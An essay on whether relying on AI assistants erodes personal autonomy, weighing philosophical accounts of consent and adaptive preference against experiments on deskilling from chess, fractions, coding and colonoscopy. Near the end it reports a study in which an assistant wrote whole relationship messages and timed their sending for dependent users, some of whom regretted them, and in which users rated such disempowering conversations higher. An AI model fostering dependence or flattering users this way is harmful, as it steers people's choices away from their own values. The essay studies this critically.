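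The driver also soon finds out whether he has reached the hospital, while the husband will never see how the marriage would have gone if he had stayed. Similarly, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* notes that the owner of a washing machine can compare its predicted finishing times with the actual ones and adjust his trust, whereas a chatbot may be reliable on one query and unreliable on the next.

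Suppose the driver can no longer check the routes his navigation picks. It adds ten minutes to every trip to take him past a sponsor's petrol stations, and he never notices. He still reaches a destination he chose, but someone else has shaped his route for their own purposes. Being able to check therefore matters even when the assistant chooses only the means. Now suppose the husband can check perfectly, by watching accurate films of both futures. In one he is calmer and often lonely, and in the other he argues with his wife and has breakfast with his daughters. He can confirm every prediction this way, but he may still not know which life he wants.

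Finally, the two cases can swap kinds of question. If the husband has already decided to leave and asks how to tell his daughters, or what custody arrangements courts usually accept, following good advice is much like following a route. Letting the navigation choose the driver's destination on a free Saturday is a game. Letting it choose the town he lives in would be as troubling as the advice about the marriage, although he would be using the same device in the same way. The difference between means and ends therefore explains most of the contrast, and the ability to check explains why reliance can be a problem even when the ends are settled.

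Many real questions call for both a forecast and a judgement about what matters. To answer "Would I be happier if I left?", the husband has to settle how much quiet and company each matter to his happiness. An adviser who applies his values also needs to know how much weight he gives each one, and the husband may have no fixed weights for loyalty and peace until he has made the decision. If he doesn't supply them, the assistant's recommendation will rely on weights from somewhere else. Schiller and colleagues observe that generative AI tends towards average outputs that rarely reflect the position of the person asking. The husband might therefore end his marriage based on an average person's view of what a marriage is for.

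### If the assistant were always available and always right

Suppose the woman's assistant never fails or errs, and she knows this. Lange's four grounds for not deferring would never arise, so his policy would be nearly the same as the complete deference he rejects. The assistant would satisfy the normal justification thesis on every question she could get wrong alone, and knowability would no longer be a problem. Raz could object only where the independence condition applies.

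On the procedural accounts, she loses no autonomy if she approves of her reliance after adequate reflection. She may approve only because she can no longer judge the advice, but that matters less in this case because better judgement would confirm that the advice was sound.

Competence theorists have to judge parts of the case separately. The ability to catch the assistant's errors is useless if it makes none, so Meyers could accept losing that skill on questions of means, but not losing the skills by which people discover and shape what they care about. Berofsky would have to say whether seeing one's situation objectively includes seeing it through an assistant. If it does, the woman has gained autonomy, but if she must see her situation for herself, she has lost some.

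On Stoljar and Knutzen's view, she has still lost something, because she acts on good reasons without being able to recognise them as good. Howell would also see a loss, but in her character. Benson could be satisfied if she still answered for what she did. Westlund would also require her to take challenges seriously but could then be satisfied too, since "it has never been wrong" would be an excellent reason to give her friends. Oshana would ask who guarantees the service and whether they could stop guaranteeing it.

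The objection about ends still holds, but its strength depends on what it means to be right about ends. If the husband's question has an answer that doesn't depend on what he cares about, the assistant could give it, and he would lack only an understanding of why it was correct. If the answer depends on values he already holds, the assistant could work it out from them, and he would lose mainly practice at deliberating. But if it depends on values he will form only in deciding, as Meyers would expect, there is nothing yet for the assistant to be right about. The assistant might predict his conclusion, but he could reach different conclusions depending on whom he talked to and which years of the marriage he thought about first. If it recommended one of them, it would be deciding for him, and the only correct reply would be that the question was still open.

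It is uncertain how many of the woman's questions are of this last kind. The question of whether physiotherapy is likely to work for her knee is not. The question of whether to take the job may be partly open, since she could discover while weighing it that she doesn't want the career it leads to. The quarrel with her brother is probably the most open.

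## Whether consent to each request covers the gradual loss

The woman voluntarily asked about the job, the quarrel and her knee, and she got what she asked for each time. But in C she also became unable to judge advice, and she never asked for that. Procedural theorists can say that her consent to each request covers this result, or that her later approval makes up for any gap in her consent. Competence theorists think she has lost autonomy whether or not she consented, but her consent still affects whether anyone has wronged her.

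### The argument from accumulation

According to the argument from accumulation, a person who consents to each step consents to the result only if they could foresee it and took it into account. No single request does detectable harm, so the woman can agree to several hundred requests without agreeing to the decline they cause.

Suppose a patient agrees to many X-rays over ten years, and her doctor truthfully tells her each time that the dose is tiny. If the doctor never mentions the total dose, her signed consent forms do not show that she accepted the total risk.

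Being able to foresee a result is different from choosing it. A man who drives home drunk is responsible if he crashes, even if he never thought about crashing, because he could have foreseen it. But he didn't choose to crash. The woman may likewise bear some responsibility for a decline she could have foreseen but did not choose.

*What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?* (Sneddon, 2001) explains how someone can choose freely at every step without running her own life. In Sneddon's terms, a person has shallow autonomy when she acts on a desire she wants to have. She has deep autonomy when she reflects on which desires and values are worth having and directs her life accordingly. Someone who wants to want coffee, but has never asked whether it deserves a place in her life, shows only shallow autonomy. Someone who hands her treatment over to a physician gives up some shallow autonomy,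 but this can serve her deep autonomy, because good health makes it easier to run her life. Each of the woman's requests may be shallowly autonomous. Whether her habit of making them expresses deep autonomy depends on whether she has considered the habit as a whole, and she could make every request freely without having done so.

The requests may also affect one another. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* reports that researchers suggest each shortcut makes the next piece of unaided work feel harder. If so, the woman's earlier requests put pressure on her to make the three-hundredth. Her satisfaction with each answer also doesn't show whether the overall effect is good for her, since Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

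### Giving up a sport

People can lose an ability gradually without ever deciding to give it up, and few people would say that this violates their autonomy. For example, a man who plays football every Thursday stays at home one week because he is tired, and after that he goes less and less often. No single missed Thursday makes a noticeable difference, but three years later he can't run for ten minutes. People lose languages, friendships and the ability to play the piano in the same way.

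The footballer did not choose the result, but nobody did anything to him that required his consent. Consent matters mainly because it removes a complaint that one person would otherwise have against another. So showing that a person did not choose a result, as the argument from accumulation does, is not enough to show that anyone wronged him.

The woman's case differs in three ways. First, everyone knows that unused muscles weaken, but fewer people may expect the same of judgement. A clear warning from the assistant would remove this difference, because a user who had read it could foresee the decline. Second, the footballer notices his decline on the stairs, and weaker legs don't affect his ability to decide whether to go back. In C, the decline has damaged the ability that the woman would use to notice it. Third, a company supplies the assistant and earns money from her requests. It may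 be able to see a pattern across many users that none of them can see alone, which would put it in the position of the doctor who knows the total dose.

A gradual loss of the ability to deliberate doesn't violate autonomy just because it builds up over many requests. But the build-up undermines a company's defence that the user agreed to everything. If the company knew that heavy use weakened its customers' judgement and didn't tell them, their consent to each request would not excuse it.

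### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

In chapter 5 of *On Liberty*, Mill considers a single free choice that gives up all later ones. He generally opposes interfering with choices that concern only the chooser, but he approves of the law's refusal to enforce a contract by which someone sells himself as a slave. He argues that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds what he chooses desirable or at least endurable, and that we leave him alone out of regard for his liberty. The slave contract defeats this purpose because the seller gives up any future use of his liberty. Once he can't leave, his staying is also no longer evidence that slavery suits him. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free".

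Mill says that these reasons apply far more widely, but not to every loss of freedom, because ordinary life continually requires people to accept some limits. An employee, for example, gives up most of her weekday mornings. Mill is concerned with whether people can get out of their commitments. He thinks they should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from any commitment that isn't about money. He also reports Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that commitments involving personal relations or services should bind people only for a limited time.

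Mill's point about liberty doesn't extend to C, because the woman can stop asking tonight and so hasn't given up her liberty as the slave has. She has lost only part of her ability to use it well, and with practice she may get some of it back. But his point about evidence does extend to C. In A, she can judge the alternatives, so her choice to continue is good evidence that the habit suits her. In C, she is free to stop but can't tell whether she should, so the fact that she continues is much weaker evidence.

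That extension has limited practical consequences. Mill is explaining why the law should not hold someone to a contract, and he does not propose to stop a man from choosing to obey a master every morning. If his argument were applied to assistants, a company could not bind the woman to its advice for ten years, but she could still choose to take that advice every day for that long.

Schwan (2013), in *J. S. Mill on Coolie Labour and Voluntary Slavery*, points out that Mill's letters also object to voluntary "coolie" contracts, which he regarded as a form of slavery. Such contracts usually bound labourers for a term of years, so permanence may not have been essential to his objection to voluntary slavery. If it was not, his argument could still apply to the woman even though her loss is reversible. But nobody can hold her to her habit the way a master could hold a coolie labourer to his work.

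Gerald Dworkin generalized the slavery passage, which Sneddon quotes, into the principle that paternalism is justified only if it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. He thought this principle would support laws requiring seat belts and motorcycle helmets. It might also support making the woman do without her assistant every Sunday, so that she could still make more kinds of decision alone. But the same reasoning could justify making the footballer go back to training, since he too would have more options if he stayed fit. The principle needs some account of which options matter. The competence view could supply one, because it distinguishes ordinary skills from those needed for self-government.

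Sneddon thinks that Mill and Dworkin both misidentify what is wrong with slavery. In Sneddon's view, slavery is wrong because it unjustly denies some people the right to direct their own lives, although they have the same capacities for doing so as everyone else. Selling oneself into slavery is unjust for the same reason, because the seller tries to give up this right while keeping the capacities it rests on. Dependence on an assistant has nearly the opposite effect on the woman in C, who keeps the right while her capacities decline. Slavery is therefore a poor model for her loss.

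### Wanting what one has become used to

If the woman's consent to the requests didn't cover the decline, perhaps her present contentment does. The usual reason for doubting this is that people come to prefer whatever they are used to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jon Elster's example of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, and he distinguishes it from learning by describing it as an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Other philosophers apply the term to preferences that result from lifelong habituation. Martha Nussbaum's example is Vasanti, an Indian woman who thought her husband's abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot.

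The woman in C now says that deciding for oneself is overrated. She might have adapted like the fox, finding decisions more unpleasant as she got worse at making them. Or she might have used to lie awake for weeks over choices that turned out no better for it, and learned from two years of asking the AI that the worry was useless. She would give the same answers to a questionnaire either way.

In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn tells them apart by whether the person can be aware of what explains her preference. In adaptation, which Colburn says involves covert influence, she is necessarily unaware of the explanation. This undermines her autonomy because she has not decided on the preference for herself. Deliberately training oneself to want something else, which Colburn calls character planning, doesn't require hiding anything. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes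 are sour if he admitted that he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. The woman, however, could say, "I ask because I've become bad at deciding," and sensibly go on asking. If she can accept that explanation and keep the preference, Colburn's objection does not apply to her.

*Colburn on covert influences* (2011), a reply in *Utilitas*, denies that Colburn has shown anything wrong with preferences formed through covert influence. The reply has a point, since many harmless tastes have causes that the people who hold them will never discover. A hidden cause is a reason to examine a preference more closely, but it isn't enough to discredit it.

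Enoch asks whether consent counts when it rests on adaptive preferences, and distinguishes two values within autonomy, sovereignty (roughly, having the final say) and nonalienation (roughly, living by one's own commitments). The woman in C has the final say over every request. It is harder to tell whether her contentment also expresses her own commitments, and a suspicion that her preferences are adaptive matters to this second question.

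One could test the suspicion by giving her back the option she has lost. Suppose she spent three months making decisions with a patient friend who asked questions but gave no advice, until she was reasonably good at it again. If she still preferred to ask the assistant, her preference would look more like something she had learned. If the preference faded as her ability returned, it would look more like the fox's. This test could mislead, because three months of deciding alone might just get her used to it. Habit shapes both preferences, so the better evidence is whether she can give reasons for hers that fit her experience of both ways of living.

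### The chess students and the help button

The woman in B wishes she would stop, so there is no contentment to explain. *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, 2025) reports an experiment with chess students which suggests that this kind of reliance can be common even among people who want to learn. Glessmer (2026) writes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the researchers recruited 216 chess club members who had trained for at least a year, about half of them aged 18 or younger. The students received $10 and could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

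For 12 weeks, alongside their usual coaching, the students played training games against a chess engine set to their level. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone received an automatic alert when a position contained an important opportunity, but the alert did not reveal the move. Afterwards the platform confirmed that the student had found the best move or explained what it was. The researchers randomly assigned some students to a version that also had a button to reveal the best move on demand.

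In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that students with the button improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those without it. The students with the button played better during training but substantially worse than the others when tested without AI help. They also played 24% fewer training games. The damage came from asking for help with problems that were difficult but within their ability, while help with very easy or very hard problems made little difference. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* adds that the gap remained in tests some weeks after the training ended.

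Even though the students knew the button's drawbacks, they went from pressing it about five times a game in the first week to 11 times a game by the twelfth. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Many said that pressing it made them feel they had accomplished less. The button reduced learning much less among more motivated students, measured by their weekly hours of chess before the study, but stronger players were no better protected than weaker ones.

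These results make it hard to treat a long series of free requests as proof of endorsement. Every press was voluntary, but many students thought they were pressing too often. The results also pose a problem for the argument from accumulation as it stands, because these students could foresee the result and did consider it. They lacked a way to act on that judgement when a difficult position came up. A person can foresee a result, reject it, and still bring it about one step at a time, so foresight alone is not consent to the overall result.

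This evidence is useful to the procedural view because it gives B a real counterpart. Frankfurt and Christman can both say that someone is less than autonomous when she relies on AI against her own settled judgement. It is uncertain how many of the students fit that description. A student might have known that the habit slowed his learning without disowning it, and accepted slower learning because he enjoyed winning. The platform's leaderboard also ranked students partly on performance, which gave them another reason to want good moves immediately.

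The experiment provides much less evidence about A and C. The students had joined to get better at chess, so asking for the move frustrated their own aim. The woman asks about her knee because she wants it to work, and she may get what she wants. If she has considered the habit and approves of it, the students' regret is no evidence that she is mistaken. Chess also has moves that an engine can identify as best, whereas her quarrel with her brother may have no answer that an AI could identify as best.

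The students did not lose skill either. Both groups improved, and Glessmer reports that both learned more than students outside the study. The button slowed their learning, which makes the experiment more relevant to a fifteen-year-old in D than to an adult who already knows how to decide. A much larger dataset suggests that what people ask about also matters. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform and found that players were far more likely to seek AI feedback after successes than after failures. Feedback on successes lowered their later performance, while feedback on failures raised it.

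### Binding a later self

When the researchers asked the students with the button what kind of training they would choose in future, the most popular answer, given by 40%, was no tips at all. Glessmer interprets this as a wish to avoid temptation. Some may have just disliked the tips, since this option would remove the automatic alerts as well as the button. But a wish to avoid temptation would make sense. Ulysses, for example, had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release.

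Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, explain in economic terms why someone might want fewer options. In their model, a researcher chooses between a short project with an immediate reward and a long one with a larger, later reward. AI makes success more likely for someone with little skill, but it prevents learning by doing. If immediate rewards are tempting and self-control takes effort, AI can leave the researcher worse off even if she never uses it, because she has to keep resisting it. Without that effort, an extra option normally couldn't make her worse off, because she could ignore it. In other cases, AI can lead her to acquire more skill.

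The woman in B could bind herself by asking a friend to change her password and keep the new one until Monday. This restricts what she can do on Sunday, but it carries out her own judgement, so it is not paternalism in the ordinary sense. She might still beg for the password on Sunday afternoon. If the friend gives it back at once, the arrangement achieves little, but if the friend refuses for good, she loses the freedom to withdraw that Mill wanted to protect. A reasonable compromise is for the friend to return it after a day's delay, which is long enough for most temptations to pass but still lets her act on a real change of mind.

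People can also commit in advance to accepting the loss. Suppose that at the start, with her judgement intact, the woman had written, "I may get worse at deciding for myself, and I accept that." This would answer the argument from accumulation, because she would have foreseen and considered the decline. It is the best case for saying that consent covers the loss, and it would weaken any later complaint that the company had misled her.

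It would not settle every question about her later life. Ulysses knew that his judgement would fail for an hour and then return, but hers might not return. Her later self would have more experience of living with the assistant than her earlier self, but would be worse at drawing conclusions from it. Neither is clearly the better judge, so an early consent should not bind her for good. Humboldt's time limit suggests that her consent could instead lapse unless she renews it after reviewing how the habit has gone. She would have to do this before she lost the ability to judge the habit, and how long that loss takes is an empirical question.

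## What experiments show about unaided skill after AI use

Researchers have recently begun to test Mill's claim that abilities weaken without use. In a typical experiment, one group works with an AI, another works without it, and then both take the same test unassisted.

If the AI group does worse, its members may have lost a skill, or they may never have gained it because they missed practice that the other group got. Or they may be as able as before but try less hard. If the woman had only stopped trying, she could still decide for herself in an emergency.

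A single test can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers can detect a loss of skill only if they also tested people before they had access to the AI, and they can encourage effort by paying for right answers. A test taken minutes after using AI can't show whether an effect lasts.

### Ten minutes of fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Anyone could skip a problem, and neither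 skipping nor mistakes affected their pay.

The second experiment repeated this with some corrections, and the third used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The table gives the average share of the last three problems that each group solved or skipped.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI use | Solved without AI use | Skipped after AI use | Skipped without AI use |
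|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Experiment 1 probably exaggerates the effect. To leave out people who could not do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that bar by copying its answers. The analysis excluded 41 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI, counting a few who failed an attention check. The group that worked alone therefore lost more of its weakest members than the AI group did.

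In experiment 2, the researchers excluded people based on three easy problems that everyone did before anyone had AI, which removed about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the people working alone a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, and removed it when the others lost the assistant, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap in solve rates fell from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The 6-point gap is the better estimate because the groups now differed in little except the AI. It amounts to about one more unsolved problem for every five or six people.

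The gap in reading was larger, at 13 points, and the difference in skipping was significant. But the reading experiment was much smaller and its pretest was a single question, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Lost skill is an unlikely explanation for these gaps, because people don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. Lower effort explains part of them. In each experiment, the extra skipping equals about half of the shortfall in problems solved. Skipping could account for at most that half, since people might have failed the problems they skipped. Lower effort could also have led to careless answers on problems they didn't skip. Missed practice probably explains much of the rest, because the people without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems themselves.

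After experiment 2, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly asked for direct answers solved 65% of the final problems and did worse than on their own pretest. The 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the people without AI. Because participants chose how to use the assistant, this comparison doesn't establish that asking for answers lowered scores or that asking for hints is safe.

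But people chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may already have differed. The remaining 12%, who never used it, solved 89% of the final problems, while the comparison group solved 77%. Both groups had worked alone, so using AI cannot have caused that difference. The non-users were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, in ways that three easy questions did not detect. The people who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated.

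### Learning a skill with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme the research was part of, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

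The gap was largest on debugging questions, which require finding what is wrong with a piece of code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, which is probably how they learned to debug. Debugging is also the part of the quiz most like the woman's problem in C, since she can no longer tell what is wrong with a recommendation.

Here too, people used the assistant in different ways. The seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, and the four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%. Because the groups were small and people chose how to use the assistant, this is weak evidence that the type of use caused the difference in scores. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern from two larger problem-solving studies, in which people who kept thinking while they had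 help did better alone afterwards. However, it concludes that its design can't show that the thinking caused the better performance.

An experiment in high-school mathematics gives better evidence that the type of help matters. Bastani and colleagues randomly gave some of roughly 1,000 students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these students did 48% better during practice than students who never had access, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version designed to guide students through the problems largely removed the harm. Because the students did not choose which version they got, differences in their motivation are less likely to explain the results.

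In two pilot studies by Shen and Tamkin, 35% and then about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use outside help, but asking may not be enough. Secret use of AI could hide a real difference between groups or create a false one, depending on who cheats.

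### When students with AI learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result under closer supervision. Proctors watched 211 undergraduates, who had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Students in randomly chosen computer labs could use any AI tool, and the others could use only ordinary sources such as web searches.

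On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students in the AI labs scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and the new essays they wrote without AI were clearer and more relevant to the question. More of the students in the AI labs had cheated on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the gain on that test.

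Several differences could explain why AI helped these students and not the people doing fractions. The students knew that tests were coming, and each right answer earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes. They were also learning facts and mechanisms, which people can pick up from a good explanation, while fractions take practice. They spent about the same time on the task with or without AI, so those who drafted less could read more, but outside a laboratory many people use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result doesn't mean widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

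They also compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. On average, access to AI raised learning by a modest 0.18 standard deviations. The losses often came from experiments where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and the gains often came from those where it acted as a coach. The average is a poor guide to the woman's future because she asks for verdicts, while some of these experiments used systems designed to teach.

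Other recent trials found little effect in either direction. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, people who had used AI did no worse once they lost it, and the less educated did slightly better. But the follow-up questions were about the task they had just finished, so they may have been answering from memory. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students who got AI early earned higher homework marks in a course on mathematical proof but showed no clear improvement on new proofs. After everyone had access, students who sent the chatbot more messages tended to score lower on the next exam. Less confident students also used AI more, so heavy use may have been a result of difficulty as well as a cause.

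The benefits may go mainly to people who are already good at learning. Contractor and Reyes found almost no gain among students in the bottom quarter by grades or admissions scores. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. The study is observational and infers AI use from people's records, but it covers years of practice instead of minutes. If the pattern is causal, it is bad news for D, because a fifteen-year-old who has never learned to decide is less likely to know how to use an assistant as a coach.

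### Doctors who already had the skill

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors lost existing skill after using AI. The 19 doctors worked at four Polish centres, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen, and they switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers looked only at examinations without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

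This is the most direct evidence of deskilling in any of these studies, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed over the same months. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of clinical deskilling and notes that seasonal changes or longer trends could also explain the result.

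A later Norwegian trial did not find a decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

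The trial was not large enough to rule out a small loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. A lasting loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, though the comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths.

Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. In that case, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they were used to AI help. Similarly, the woman might decide badly on her first Sunday without the assistant and much better after a month.

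A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

### From test problems to life decisions

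None of these studies tested how people decide what to do with their lives. The woman has more reason to think hard about her knee than an online participant paid $3.40 has to think about fractions. In C, she also had years of practice at making decisions before she found the assistant, so her skill may be harder to lose than what a programmer learned about Trio in half an hour. But she has relied on AI for two years, far longer than participants used it in the randomised experiments.

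Knowing Trio or what an adenoma looks like would not help her with her brother. If relying on AI for one task affects very different decisions, it probably does so through more general abilities. Liu and colleagues propose persistence and self-monitoring.

Persistence is continuing with a problem when the answer doesn't come quickly. The woman needs it to keep thinking about the job through an evening when both choices look bad. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. If so, help with one task could make people less patient with others. But they did not test this explanation, and in their best-controlled experiment on fractions, the difference in how often people skipped problems could be due to chance.

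Their experiments also tested people on the same kind of task that the AI had helped them with. Nobody who used AI for fractions was then tested on reading without it. The chess students with the help button also took their tests in chess. The results therefore suggest that AI can reduce persistence in more than one kind of task, but not that the effect spreads from one kind to another.

On self-monitoring, or metacognition, Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never work unaided don't find out what they are capable of. The evidence is mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites work by Fan and colleagues on reduced self-monitoring among people using AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which experienced software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower.

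Participants in other experiments judged their own learning well. Shen and Tamkin's AI group reported learning less than the other programmers did, and they had in fact learned less. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had used AI estimated that it had raised their test scores by 3.8 points, close to the measured 5.1. Students who had not used it guessed that it would have raised theirs by 25. Evidently, people can still judge what they have learned after a short period of AI use. But it is easier to notice that one doesn't understand a programming library like Trio than that one has become worse at weighing a mother's needs against a career.

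Studies of how people check factual claims come closer to testing the ability the woman lacks in C, which is judging advice. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), with participants in the United States, India and Singapore, found that using a chatbot did not lastingly improve people's ability to judge claims. They became slightly worse, though the decline could be due to chance. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy on new claims, measured just after they had used AI, fell over several weeks. The study had no comparison group without AI, so boredom, for example, might explain the fall. Both studies tested judgements of fact, whereas many of the woman's questions are partly about her values.

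The experiments support a worry about D more than one about C. They give good evidence that people can fail to gain a skill when AI does the practice for them. Mill, Meyers and Vallor give independent reasons to think that people learn to deliberate by practising. If they are right, a girl who hands over her hard choices to an AI assistant from the age of fifteen will probably learn less about making them, unless the assistant makes her do some of the work. The experienced doctors are the closest parallel to C, but the Polish and Norwegian results leave open whether they lost any skill or only searched less carefully while they still used AI for part of the week.

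## What studies show about AI advice on personal decisions

Some researchers have studied how people use AI for questions like the woman's, about work, health and family. Some read what people had asked AI assistants, while others gave people an AI adviser for between twenty minutes and eight weeks and questioned them afterwards. These researchers have learned a lot about how readily people take personal advice from AI, but much less about whether taking it makes them worse at deciding.

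### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, looking for situational disempowerment: false beliefs, and judgements or actions that don't fit a person's own values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. They looked for three kinds:

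- Reality distortion potential: the assistant could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against him.
- Value judgement distortion potential: the user hands over moral judgements, such as whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values, such as what to write to a partner after a quarrel.

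To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model screened out those that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of potential. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, so the rates are rough estimates.

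The model also graded four "amplifying factors": treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, vulnerability, and reliance. The researchers expected these factors to make disempowerment more likely, though they don't disempower anyone by themselves. The model graded reliance on the following scale.

| Level | Signs in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The AI is one resource among many, and the user functions normally without it |
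| Mild | The user checks it habitually or feels uneasy without it, but still copes |
| Moderate | The user has difficulty functioning without it, is distressed when it is unavailable, and takes many problems to it |
| Severe | The user cannot function without it |

The woman in A would rate as none or mild. In C she should rate as moderate or worse, but a reader might miss this because someone who always has her assistant available has few chances to show distress at losing it.

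Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up some 40% of all use. The risk for someone who asks questions like the woman's is therefore higher than the overall average.

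When users delegated actions to the assistant, it most often wrote complete scripts, usually for personal relationships, and users appeared to send them unchanged. Some kept asking for the next romantic message over 50 or 100 exchanges, and the assistant told them how many hours to wait before sending it. Users with severe reliance asked whether to shower or eat first. Some kept coming back after saying they meant to act on their own, much like the woman in B. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people whose other sources of support were missing, estranged or rejected. Khader's warning about taking away a person's only adviser would apply to many of them.

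Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened. They found signs of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations, about 270 of the 1.5 million, and of distorted belief in 0.048%. They detected no cases of distorted value judgement. Some users regretted sending AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives, saying things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

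These remarks are the study's best evidence of a failure of authenticity, because the users disowned what they had done. The true number of such cases is probably higher, since the study could count only users who returned to the same conversation and complained. But many of the messages had ended in rejection or a worse quarrel, so some users may have disowned them because they failed, and would have accepted them as their own if they had worked.

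### Approval and regret

The finding that users rate potentially disempowering conversations higher comes from a second dataset of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. It held for all three kinds of disempowerment potential. But the share of thumbs up was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. It was above average when they had taken on false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

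So users' approval fell mainly when they could see that something had gone wrong. An immediate thumbs up is therefore poor evidence of reflective endorsement. Sharma and colleagues allow for another explanation, that many people simply want to defer. A procedural theorist could accept this and ask whether those people would still want to defer after thinking about it.

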